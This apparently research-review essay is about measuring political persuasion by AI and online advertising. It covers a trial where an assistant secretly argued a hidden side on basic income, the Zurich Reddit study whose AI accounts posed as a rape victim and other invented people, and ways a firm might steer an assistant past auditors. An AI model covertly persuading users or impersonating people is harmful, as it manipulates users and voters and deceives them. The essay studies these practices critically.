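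They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also plausibly want to promote it. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, basic income rarely came up. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The covert group held more than 92,000 conversations, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. When only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers added suggested economic topics and an economic news story to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

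The assistant would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

| | Shift on the opinion index (95% interval) | Shift if the policy were put to a vote (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 SD (about 0 to 0.069) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
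| One open conversation | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Both rows come from the same trial and questions, so the tenfold difference on the index isn't due to a different sample or issue. Seven weekly surveys during the trial also detected no covert effect and no sign of one building up.

Timing probably accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but a participant in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the subject could have come up. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among them and 0.059 SD among people who had such a conversation in the previous week. The researchers defined these groups by how people used the assistant, so the pattern is only suggestive. Even the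 larger effect is less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

### Why people who heard the arguments barely moved

The covert effect of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never heard an argument. The hidden instruction made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60% who encountered the subject, partly because some mentions did not take a side. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation, their average shift was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 SD after statistical adjustments (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.136).

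People who heard the arguments in a covert conversation shifted their views only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, so the smaller effect of covert persuasion was not just due to people seldom hearing the arguments. The most likely reason is that a passing remark persuades weakly. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and the user was there to talk about something else.

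Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. These participants moved 0.17 SD further toward that view than people whose assistant gave a balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, but it suggests that a hidden instruction can shift opinions reasonably well once people are discussing the subject.

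The models could also persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who gave the assistant more openings to raise basic income were more persuaded. They predicted the number of openings by replaying each participant's conversations from before the trial. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. However, the covert effect was no larger in the group with the most openings. The researchers took this as further evidence that brief mentions do little.

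That conclusion may be right, but this test adds little support for it. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. Judging from the precision of the full sample, the standard error of that difference is about 0.044 SD, so the trial would usually have failed to detect the extra persuasion even if it was there.

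### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them. Both differences were about 0.12 or 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The covert group was also a little less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. In the open conversation, people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 SD, about 12 times the increase in the covert group.

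Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that secretly steers its assistant risks losing customers. Participants' behavior during the trial supports this less than their statements do. The covert group kept using the assistant about as much as the other participants did, and trusted it about as much. Because participants were paid to use the assistant, nobody knows how many would otherwise have stopped.

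Still, restraint may not have produced more persuasion for each unit of suspicion. The covert instruction raised suspicion by about 0.13 SD and moved opinion by 0.034 SD, a ratio of roughly four to one, and the ratio for the open conversation was about the same. The covert figures are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

### Limits in both directions

Several features of the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Basic income is a low-profile issue that does not divide people strictly by party, and the researchers expected a smaller effect in a prominent election. They also paid people to keep talking and changed the home page to create opportunities for persuasion. An assistant would have far fewer chances to persuade an ordinary user who asks for recipes twice a week.

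Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. A company could use a more forceful instruction than the study used, or train its model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not do. It could also steer which sources the assistant finds in a web search. People who have relied on an assistant for years may trust it more than participants trusted one they had used for a month. Participants had also been told, when they agreed to take part, that they might see persuasive information.

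A company could also promote a general political outlook instead of one policy, which would give its assistant many more chances to persuade users. The researchers argue that this would leave traces across many subjects and make the steering easier for outside auditors to find.

The trial also doesn't show how long the effects last. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. That survey would probably have revealed little about the covert effect of 0.034 SD, but it could easily have measured what remained of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect. In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, 14% of the effect on policy views remained after five to ten months. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, about 0.05 SD would remain, not far above the covert effect. An assistant that people use every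 day can keep mentioning its subject until polling day, so the tenfold difference may overstate the advantage of a single open conversation held months before a vote.

### What the trial means for a close election

The 1-point shift does not predict how a steered assistant would affect an election, because the assistant in the trial always argued against the participant's own view. A company that favoured one candidate would have its assistant argue for that candidate with everyone, including existing supporters.

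Suppose voters are evenly divided between two candidates and half of them use an assistant with a hidden instruction to favour one. Only the users who support the other candidate, a quarter of all voters, can switch. If they moved as much as the trial's participants did, the favoured candidate would gain 0.25 percentage points. With the trial's interval, the result would range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9.

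A gain of 0.25 points would have been five times what was needed to reverse the result in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District in 2026. Reversing the result in the race for Florida's chief financial officer would have taken 0.93 points, just above the top of the range. The trial is therefore good evidence against an assistant like this one causing a landslide. It cannot show whether the same assistant would have changed the result in Minnesota, because the range includes both no effect and an effect many times the size needed.

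The calculation also assumes that voters change their choice of candidate as easily as their opinion of basic income, which probably overestimates the persuader's influence. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies. Their data support this for the typical user of an assistant with brief hidden prompts. They also accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

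### AI advertisements on live platforms

Advertisers can test AI-written messages on people who have not joined a study. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to write advertisements for a travel article in the Guardian and ran the best ones on Meta's platforms in the UK. They compared text tailored to men, women, young adults or people over 55 with untailored AI text and with a picture that had no text.

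Tailoring did not consistently lead more people to like, share or otherwise interact with the advertisements. Among women, 27% of those reached interacted with a version in language meant for women and 21% with the untailored text, but 26% interacted with the picture alone. Among people over 55, 14% interacted with a version in language meant for their age group, compared with 19% for the untailored text.

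Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people in each group, so the tests could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than around 7 percentage points. They could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. AI also wrote all the texts, so the trial does not show whether AI advertisements do better than ones that people write.

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question for images with a much larger comparison, using records from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In campaigns that used both kinds of image, people clicked on advertisements with AI-generated images 0.76% of the time and on those with human-made images 0.65% of the time. With about 370 million showings, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

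But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only advertisements created by the same advertiser on the same day for the same campaign. The click rate for AI images was then about 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19% lower to 6% higher. The first figure was extremely precise because it came from hundreds of millions of showings, but the comparison was unfair because it mixed campaigns with different products and click rates.

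The images came from a generator that Taboola offered in 2023, and newer generators make more realistic images. This could matter because Exner and colleagues found that AI images did better than human-made ones when people could not tell the images were AI-generated.

### Why clicks are not persuasion

A click shows that an advertisement got someone's attention. A supporter of the tram line may click on an advertisement for it to find out where the stops will be, and an opponent may click to leave an angry comment. A third voter may read "twelve minutes to the hospital", change her mind and scroll on. An evaluator who counts clicks would record two successes and miss the only person the advertisement persuaded.

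Clicks are a poor guide even to sales. In Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer's research on Meta's platforms, estimates that credited an advertisement with whatever people did after clicking on it explained only 19% of the variation in campaigns' measured effects. Exner and colleagues also looked at purchases and found no detectable difference between AI-generated and human-made images in how many clicks led to a purchase, though their estimate was imprecise.

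Asking people which message they prefer does not solve the problem. El Fraihi and colleagues showed their advertisements to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults all preferred the untailored text, yet it had done no better than the others on Meta. People over 55 expected their peers to like the tailored language best, but it had done badly with that age group. Cheung (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that participants rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones. Yet people advised by AI made donation decisions no different from those of people advised by a human or by nobody.

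### How a platform sends two advertisements to different people

Comparing two advertisements on a live platform is difficult, even when measuring a better outcome than clicks, because the platform tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. The advertiser can have users randomly split into two groups, one for each advertisement, but the platform still decides who within each group sees it.

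Suppose that 3% of students and 1% of pensioners click on any advertisement about the tram, whatever it says. The platform shows the first version to an audience that is 80% students and the second to an audience that is 80% pensioners. The first gets a click rate of 2.6% and the second 1.4%. The first seems almost twice as good, even though each group would click equally often on either version, and a larger test would only make this misleading result more precise.

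An advertisement's wording alone can change who sees it. El Fraihi and colleagues ran some of their advertisements without telling Meta whom to target. When an advertisement was a picture without text, 63% of the people it reached were men. Adding text in language meant for women lowered that share to 54%. Text written for people over 55 backfired in two of its three versions, and cut that group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%. An AI system that rewrites an advertisement may therefore change who sees it as well as how they respond.

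*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (four of its five authors work for Meta) measured how common this is. In 181,890 tests that compared one advertisement with another, 22% of the differences between the two audiences in characteristics such as age or past activity were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, only 0.16% were that large. Those tests stay balanced because, as with ghost ads, the platform selects people in both groups the same way.

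Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by asking the platform to reach as many people as possible, instead of seeking clicks or purchases, and by fixing the same budget, audience and placement for both versions. The Meta researchers found no sign of imbalance in tests set up this way, but they could find only 20 such tests among those advertisers had already run. Outside researchers cannot check properly for imbalance, because Meta reports only the age and gender of each audience.

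An evaluator could instead give each version its own comparison group that sees no advertisement, and survey everyone's opinions. She could then reliably estimate each version's effect on the people it reached, but she still could not attribute a difference between the two effects to the wording alone, because the platform chooses who sees each version. This is a serious problem if she wants to know whether AI writes more persuasive advertisements than people do. It may not matter if she wants to know what an AI campaign would achieve in practice, since the platform would choose the audience in a real campaign too.

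### Realism and consent

The most realistic test of covert persuasion would use people who do not know they are being tested. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such a test from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind can award a mark called a delta to the person who persuaded them. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

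Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 18% of replies tailored to the person's inferred characteristics earned a delta, compared with 17% of untailored replies, 9% of replies from a model trained to write like the forum's users, and 3% of human comments. It also reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the replies, so the test seems to have been as realistic as the researchers hoped.

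The experiment was much weaker as a comparison between AI and people. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but they didn't randomize between AI and human replies. The human figure covered everyone who commented, however little effort they made, while the AI drafted 16 replies to each post and another model chose the best. The researchers also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%, although that count is not strictly comparable with the draft's. People who post on this forum have asked to be challenged, so they may be unusually willing to concede a point.

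The replies included false personal histories. The forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor replies, the researchers had another AI infer people's age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* showed that the instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

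The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment, saying that disclosing the use of AI would have made it unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. They had read every reply before posting it, to screen out harmful ones. The university at first called the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

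The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, so the test that came closest to real covert persuasion produced only a disputed draft. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would consult online communities before such studies in future.

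Some critics think that getting each person's permission would not have been enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI replies, argues that such experiments can harm a whole community and that researchers may need to consult the community first. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would stop trusting the forum if they could not tell whether they were talking to bots. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which she wrote with Zimmer and Matias, condemns the Zurich study but supports experiments of this general kind, arguing that researchers can test technology openly and ethically.

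Researchers still run experiments without consent. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts, some posing as human, to give awards to Reddit users. The researchers did not ask the users first and planned to explain the study afterwards in a public post. El Fraihi and colleagues did not tell Meta's users that AI had written the advertisements, partly because a label could have changed how people and the platform responded. An award or an advertisement for a travel article is much less likely to hurt anyone than an invented story of rape, but the people in these studies also had no chance to refuse.

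Researchers can compromise by asking for consent while holding back the details. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented, talked with a chatbot with a hidden aim, and learned the aim at the end of the session. Explaining afterwards can also undo some of the harm. Costello and colleagues found that after an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, corrections reversed the increase in belief.

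Velez and colleagues also obtained consent, and mentioned persuasion only in general terms, weeks before it began. This notice probably put people less on their guard than a warning just before a conversation would have, but nobody has measured how much it weakened the persuasive effect.

Participants' consent would not settle whether a trial on a real election is acceptable, because the trial could change the result. Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point takes about 45,000 people in each group. A shift of that size would change about 450 votes in the group using the assistant, and in Minnesota's 1st District 159 would have been enough to reverse the result. Researchers could have the assistant argue for each candidate with half of the group so that the effects roughly cancelled out, but they would still be trying to change how tens of thousands of people voted.

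## Withholding content from random users or regions

A company or campaign that already reaches millions of people can measure its influence with a withholding trial, in which it removes some content for randomly chosen users or regions and compares them with everyone else. The trial does not show anyone arguments they would not otherwise have seen, so it is easier to defend during a real election than a trial that adds persuasion. It could still change a close result if it took one side's messages away from enough voters.

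The measured effect depends on what replaces the withheld content. If a platform replaces an advertisement for the tram line with one for shoes, the comparison measures the effect of the tram advertisement. If the platform instead shows a message opposing the tram line, the comparison mixes the effects of two political messages.

### Finding the people who would have seen it

Many users would never have seen the withheld content, and including them dilutes the measured effect. One remedy is to show the control group an unrelated placebo ad, as in Yahoo's trial for a retailer. This works well when researchers decide who sees what. In the survey experiments reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), some participants saw a campaign ad and others saw a car insurance ad.

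Placebos can fail on a platform that picks an audience for each advertisement, because it may show the placebo and the campaign's advertisement to different kinds of people.

Ghost ads, the platform's records of who would have seen the withheld advertisement, avoid this problem. The platform treats both groups identically until the campaign's advertisement wins the auction for a space on someone's screen, and only then withholds it from the comparison group. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) also describes "predicted ghost ads", which use the same method for both groups to forecast who would see the advertisement.

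### Six weeks without political advertisements

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large withholding trial on both platforms before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns the platforms, invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and 75,276 of them, about one in 195, completed the first survey. Of these, 36,906 were randomly assigned to the groups that tested advertising, and the others took part in separate studies. The advertising groups on Instagram had 25,925 people.

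From 24 September to 3 November, Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of one group on each platform and showed the next non-political advertisement instead. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or website visitors. The comparison groups saw their feeds as usual. Participants knew that the study might change what they saw, but not that it concerned advertising.

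The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 132 political advertisements over the period, or 23 a week. The median was 9 a week, since a few people who saw a great many raised the average. Instagram users saw about 6 a week on average.

The researchers measured nine main outcomes:

- knowledge of the election and the news
- hostility towards the other party
- polarization on issues
- belief that the election was legitimate
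- political participation, including donations
- engagement with political posts
- opinion of Donald Trump
- turnout
- vote for president

Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, on either platform, after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Official records of voting and donations also showed no detectable effect. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans, or between undecided voters and everyone else.

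One reason may be that most of these advertisements were not meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook comparison group saw, 46% were meant to raise donations and 26% to persuade. Campaigns mostly showed them to their own supporters, and people who said they were undecided saw fewer political advertisements than those who had decided. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about how campaigns used social media in late 2020, but much weaker evidence about what they could achieve with messages aimed at undecided voters.

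### What the intervals leave open

The trial was precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.043 SD on knowledge, polarization, participation and belief in the election's legitimacy, and larger than 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump.

The bounds on voting are 100 times wider than the article states. It says that the trial ruled out effects of more than 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points" on turnout and the vote for Trump, respectively. The turnout figure would mean that the trial could detect one extra voter in 14,500 people, which is impossible with a survey of this size. In the supplementary tables that Allcott and colleagues published, turnout is 1 for people who voted and 0 for people who did not, and the vote is 1 for Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. The bounds are therefore shares, and the correct figures are 0.69 and 2.7 percentage points.

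The vote figure measures Trump's margin over Biden because votes are coded from −1 to 1. Each person who switches between them therefore counts twice. The intervals below are calculated from the rounded estimates and standard errors in the supplement, so they can be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| Content removed | Change in turnout (95% interval) | Change in Trump's margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
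| All political advertisements, Facebook | −1.2 points (−2.6 to 0.2) | 0.5 points (−1.5 to 2.5) |
| Targeted advertisements only, Facebook | −0.6 points (−2.0 to 0.8) | 2.7 points (0.7 to 4.7) |
| All political advertisements, Instagram | −0.5 points (−1.7 to 0.7) | 0.8 points (−1.0 to 2.6) |

The turnout bound of 0.69 points applies only to the possibility that advertisements discourage voting. The Facebook data are also consistent with advertisements having raised turnout by as much as 2.6 points.

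A change of 2.7 points in the margin would decide many elections. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than one point each, and the 2026 race for Florida's chief financial officer was decided by 1.9. The estimates are even less precise for the swing states, where removing all political advertisements from Facebook changed Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 0.7 points, with an interval from about −1.0 to 2.3. At the upper end, the margin would move by 4.6 points.

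The bound of 2.7 points also leaves out the group that lost only targeted advertisements, whose interval reaches 4.7 and excludes zero. Allcott and colleagues think this result is probably a fluke. Removing all advertisements, including the targeted ones, had no such effect. The apparent effect came mainly from people who would have seen few political advertisements, and there was no matching change in opinions of Trump. The trial also ran 27 tests, covering nine outcomes in each of three treatment groups. If advertising had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 24% chance that at least one result would be this strong or nearly so (p < 0.01).

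### What $1,000 could have bought

Removing every political advertisement takes away both parties' messages, whose effects could cancel out. But people mostly saw advertisements from their own side, so removing all of them for Democrats was much like removing only the Democratic ones, and likewise for Republicans. Allcott and colleagues used this to estimate what a party gained from advertising. They assumed that a message from the other party had an equal and opposite effect, and that 1,000 showings cost $25.10.

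The answer depends on which advertisements count as presidential. A broad definition classifies them by their text, and a narrow one by financial ties to a campaign or party. The estimated effect per person is the same under both definitions, but less money produced it under the narrow one.

| Gain to a party per $1,000 of extra advertising | Broad definition (95% interval) | Narrow definition (95% interval) |
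|---|---|---|
| Net votes | 14 (−1 to 30) | 37 (−3 to 77) |
| Additional voters | −7 (−23 to 9) | −17 (−58 to 24) |
| Contributions | $687 (−$833 to $2,208) | $1,763 (−$2,138 to $5,665) |

The article's main upper bounds, which use the broad definition, are 30 net votes, 8.7 additional voters and $2,208 in contributions. For comparison, it cites an estimate that television advertising wins about six votes per $1,000. The trial's results are therefore consistent with Facebook advertising being worthless or five times as effective as television. At the top of the interval, the donations alone would have more than paid for the advertisements.

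Lewis and Rao found this problem with retailers. Under the broad definition, the extra advertising cost only $1.39 a person, so it could pay for itself with an effect too small for the trial to detect.

The estimate for net votes also came close to statistical significance. Among supporters of either party, advertising from their own side appeared to raise that party's margin by 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The estimate is about 1.8 standard errors above zero, enough to pass the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues used in their chatbot trial. Allcott and colleagues had not planned such a test, and they examined many outcomes, so this is at most a hint of an effect. Still, the result shows that a finding of "no detectable effect" can depend on the test as well as the data.

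### What many trials show together

Pooling gives a more precise average and shows how much effects differ from one campaign to another. If *k* trials each have a standard error of *SE*, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of *τ* (tau), the standard error of the pooled average is

√((SE² + τ²)/*k*)

Suppose that 50 trials each have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. A single trial could reliably detect only an effect of 12 points or more. Pooling the trials reduces the standard error to 0.63 points, which makes an effect of 1.9 points detectable. Making each trial enormous would reduce the standard error only to 0.28 points, because the campaigns' true effects would still differ.

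Commercial advertisers have pooled experiments on a larger scale. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's advertising network, with an average of 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions by 8%. Chance could not plausibly explain either increase across that many experiments.

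Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on political campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on how Americans vote in general elections. They had less evidence on television and online advertising but guessed that the effect was also zero.

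In the pooled data, campaigns run months before a general election often changed people's minds when researchers measured the effect straight away, but the effect faded before polling day. The same tactics usually did nothing close to the vote. A single trial near election day would have missed this pattern, and a single early one would have made campaigns look more powerful than they were.

Persuasion did work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. AI persuasion may well follow the same pattern. If so, the risk is greatest in local races and contests like the tram referendum, where people also most often ask chatbots for help. But Kalla and Broockman did not study AI, and the effects of a personal conversation that continues until polling day might not fade as those of a leaflet do.

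Coppock and colleagues pooled 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. On average, seeing one advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.020) and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7). Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and the effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

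They also showed how misleading a few published trials could be. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen a large negative effect in May, two more negative effects in October, and a large positive one near the end of the campaign. Theorists might then have tried to explain why persuasion backfired in the spring. Across all 59 results, most of the variation looks like chance.

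The researchers estimated that the true effects on voting intentions varied by about 2 percentage points between advertisements. They call this variation small, and it is small compared with popular fears. But if the estimate is right, some advertisements would move voting intentions by 3 or 4 points among people who had just watched them, which matters in a close race. The estimate is uncertain because the data were also consistent with no variation.

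Some practitioners object that experiments like these test too small a dose. One pollster compared them to checking someone's health after a single potato chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this objection by testing a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It withheld all the ads from a random group of voters, at first only to measure its own performance. Voters whom the platform could identify saw an average of 754 ads.

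Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among people assigned to see the campaign, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. Both changes helped Biden, but they almost cancelled out in the average. The difference between them was 0.7 points, with an interval from about zero to 1.4, so it was barely statistically significant.

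Even with 2 million people, the trial could not measure whom people voted for, because the researchers had official records only of who voted. They also did not know exactly who had seen the campaign, because Facebook told them it had matched 60% of the treatment group to accounts but not which 60%. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes the conclusions.

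### What people pass on to each other

All these comparisons assume that withholding content from someone protects them from its influence. But a woman who sees the case for the tram may repeat it to her husband, whose feed did not include it. Such an effect on people outside the treated group is called spillover.

Suppose that seeing a campaign raises a person's support for the tram by 1 percentage point, and that conversation adds another half a point if all of that person's friends see it too. A campaign that reaches the whole town then raises support by 1.5 points. In a trial that withholds the campaign from a random half of residents, about half of each person's friends see it, so conversation adds a quarter of a point in both groups. Support rises by 1.25 points among people who see the campaign and by 0.25 points among those who don't. The difference is 1 point, which underestimates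 the effect of the town-wide campaign by a third, and recruiting more people would not correct the error.

Spillover can also make the trial's estimate too high. If a newspaper reveals that the campaign uses bots, the story may turn readers in both groups against the tram. The campaign could then reduce overall support for the tram, even though people who saw its content still like the tram slightly more than those who didn't.

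The comparison also misses the effect of a rival's response. Kalla and Broockman point out that opponents normally don't know who is in which group, so they cannot direct their reply at only one. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether a message persuades anyone, but hinders a regulator who wants to know what happens to an election when one party starts using persuasive chatbots and the other follows.

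The Facebook and Instagram trials and the Acronym trial randomized individuals, so they can't show how much people passed on to others. They measured whole campaigns in the sense that they withheld all of the advertisements from some people, but those people's friends and family mostly still received them.

### The price of randomizing regions

Researchers can capture much of the spillover by withholding content from whole regions. Neighbours, colleagues, married couples and readers of the same local newspaper then mostly belong to the same group. Officials also publish election results by region, so researchers can measure votes without asking people how they voted.

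This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same region have much in common besides the campaign. A factory closure or an unpopular mayor can move thousands of votes at once, and a comparison between regions may mistake this for persuasion. Let *ρ* (rho) be the share of the variation in votes that lies between regions, and let each region have *m* people. If *s* is the standard deviation for individuals, the variance of a region's average is

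*ρs*² + (1 − *ρ*)*s*²/*m* = (*s*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the *m* people were unrelated, the variance would be only *s*²/*m*. The sample is therefore as informative as a sample of unrelated people that is smaller by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Suppose a platform randomizes 200 regions of 100,000 people each, and *ρ* is 0.001. The factor is 1 + 99,999 × 0.001, or about 101, so the 20 million people provide only as much precision as about 198,000 people randomized individually. With an effective 99,000 in each group, the standard error for an evenly divided vote is 0.22 percentage points. By the planning rule of three standard errors, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.7 points. If the platform had randomized the same 20 million people individually, it could have detected an effect a tenth of that size.

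Adding people to each region barely helps. With a million people per region, the trial would cover 200 million people, but they would count as 199,800, less than 1% more than before. Only adding regions makes a real difference. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would take about 9,100 regions of 100,000 people, or 910 million people.

Even these figures assume that regional results are very predictable. A *ρ* of 0.001 means that regions differ by a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Real places differ far more, so researchers would have to predict each region's result from past elections and study only the difference between the actual and predicted results. If those predictions were typically off by 5 points, *ρ* would be 0.01. The 20 million people would then be equivalent to an effective sample of 20,000, and the trial could not reliably detect an effect smaller than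 about 2.1 points.

Smaller regions would give researchers more units to randomize, but people would cross the boundaries more often to work, shop and talk. An advertisement also has to reach enough people in each region. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of Facebook and Instagram advertisements in Florida by comparing votes across precincts. Their estimate for the whole campaign was small and fairly precise, but voters in the treated areas saw only one or two of the advertisements on average. Expressed as votes won per 1,000 showings, the estimate has a standard error of 5 to 8 votes, depending on whether one counts all adults or only those who voted. For the Facebook trial, the standard error is 0.2 under the broad definition. A Berlin trial cited by Allcott and colleagues was much more precise than the Florida one, with a standard error of 0.66 across 189 postal districts,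 partly because its campaign showed each voter about 15 advertisements.

### Trials that an AI company could run

An AI company could withhold a feature, such as personalized answers about politics, from a random 1% of its users. With 100 million users in a country, a million would go without it. The size of this smaller group limits the trial's precision. For a yes-or-no outcome that the company could observe for everyone, the standard error would be 0.05 percentage points, and the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.15 percentage points.

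A company rarely observes such an outcome because its logs contain conversations but not votes. It could look users up in official turnout records, but Allcott and colleagues found a reliable match for only 48% of their participants. At that rate, the smallest detectable effect on turnout rises to about 0.2 points.

The company would have to run surveys to measure opinions or choice of candidate. If it invited all 100 million users, and they responded and dropped out at the same rates as the Facebook participants, about 375,000 would finish. Suppose the company withheld the feature from half of the people who joined, and their earlier answers explained half of the variance, as in the eight-week chatbot trial. It could then reliably detect a shift of about 0.35 points. No outside researcher could detect a shift nearly that small, but it is still seven times the shift that would have reversed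 the result in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District.

Withholding help with politics from real users could keep some of them from voting, because they wouldn't get an answer when they ask where to vote. The company could instead answer both groups and randomize only one feature, such as whether the assistant remembers a user's political views or offers arguments unprompted. This would measure the effect of that feature, but not of the assistant as a whole.

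A staggered release would withhold a feature only temporarily. Companies often introduce new products gradually, and they could choose the order at random. In the example with 200 regions, 20 could receive a new assistant each week for ten weeks, and researchers could compare the regions that had it with those still waiting. But an election happens on one day, and the comparison is most precise if half of the regions have the assistant by then. If 180 of the 200 already have it, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect rises from 0.7 to 1.1 points. In either case, they would miss effects that build up over a year.

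A company needs to give people access to a model in random order, because offering it first to paying customers or to people who ask for it introduces selection bias into the comparison.

An AI company can easily switch off an instruction it wrote, but a social network that wanted to withhold AI-written political posts would have to identify them first. That is probably harder than identifying all posts about politics and social issues, and the system Meta used in 2020 to do the latter caught 82% of such posts in English. If a similar system missed 18% of the persuasive posts, the difference between the groups would shrink by about 18%, and the trial would need 49% more people to detect it.

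Meta chose to collaborate with the academics in 2020, and Acronym chose to withhold its advertisements. A company secretly steering its users would have no reason to do either, so someone would have to compel it. The right to inspect its records would not be enough, because they show what users did with the content, not what they would have done without it. The company would have to change its service for randomly chosen people. A legislature could give a regulator the power to order this, an agency could demand it in a settlement, or a government department could make it a condition of a contract.

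Even then, the company would control much of the evidence. It decides which content counts as political, delivers the treatment, and knows who received it. The academics who led the 2020 study secured unusually strong terms. They had final authority over the analysis and the text, and Meta had no right to block publication. But they still depended on Meta's decisions and data. They had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped serving political advertisements on 4 November. Records of which advertisements people saw were missing for many Instagram users, and the researchers had to redefine their measure of engagement because Meta could not supply some of the data.

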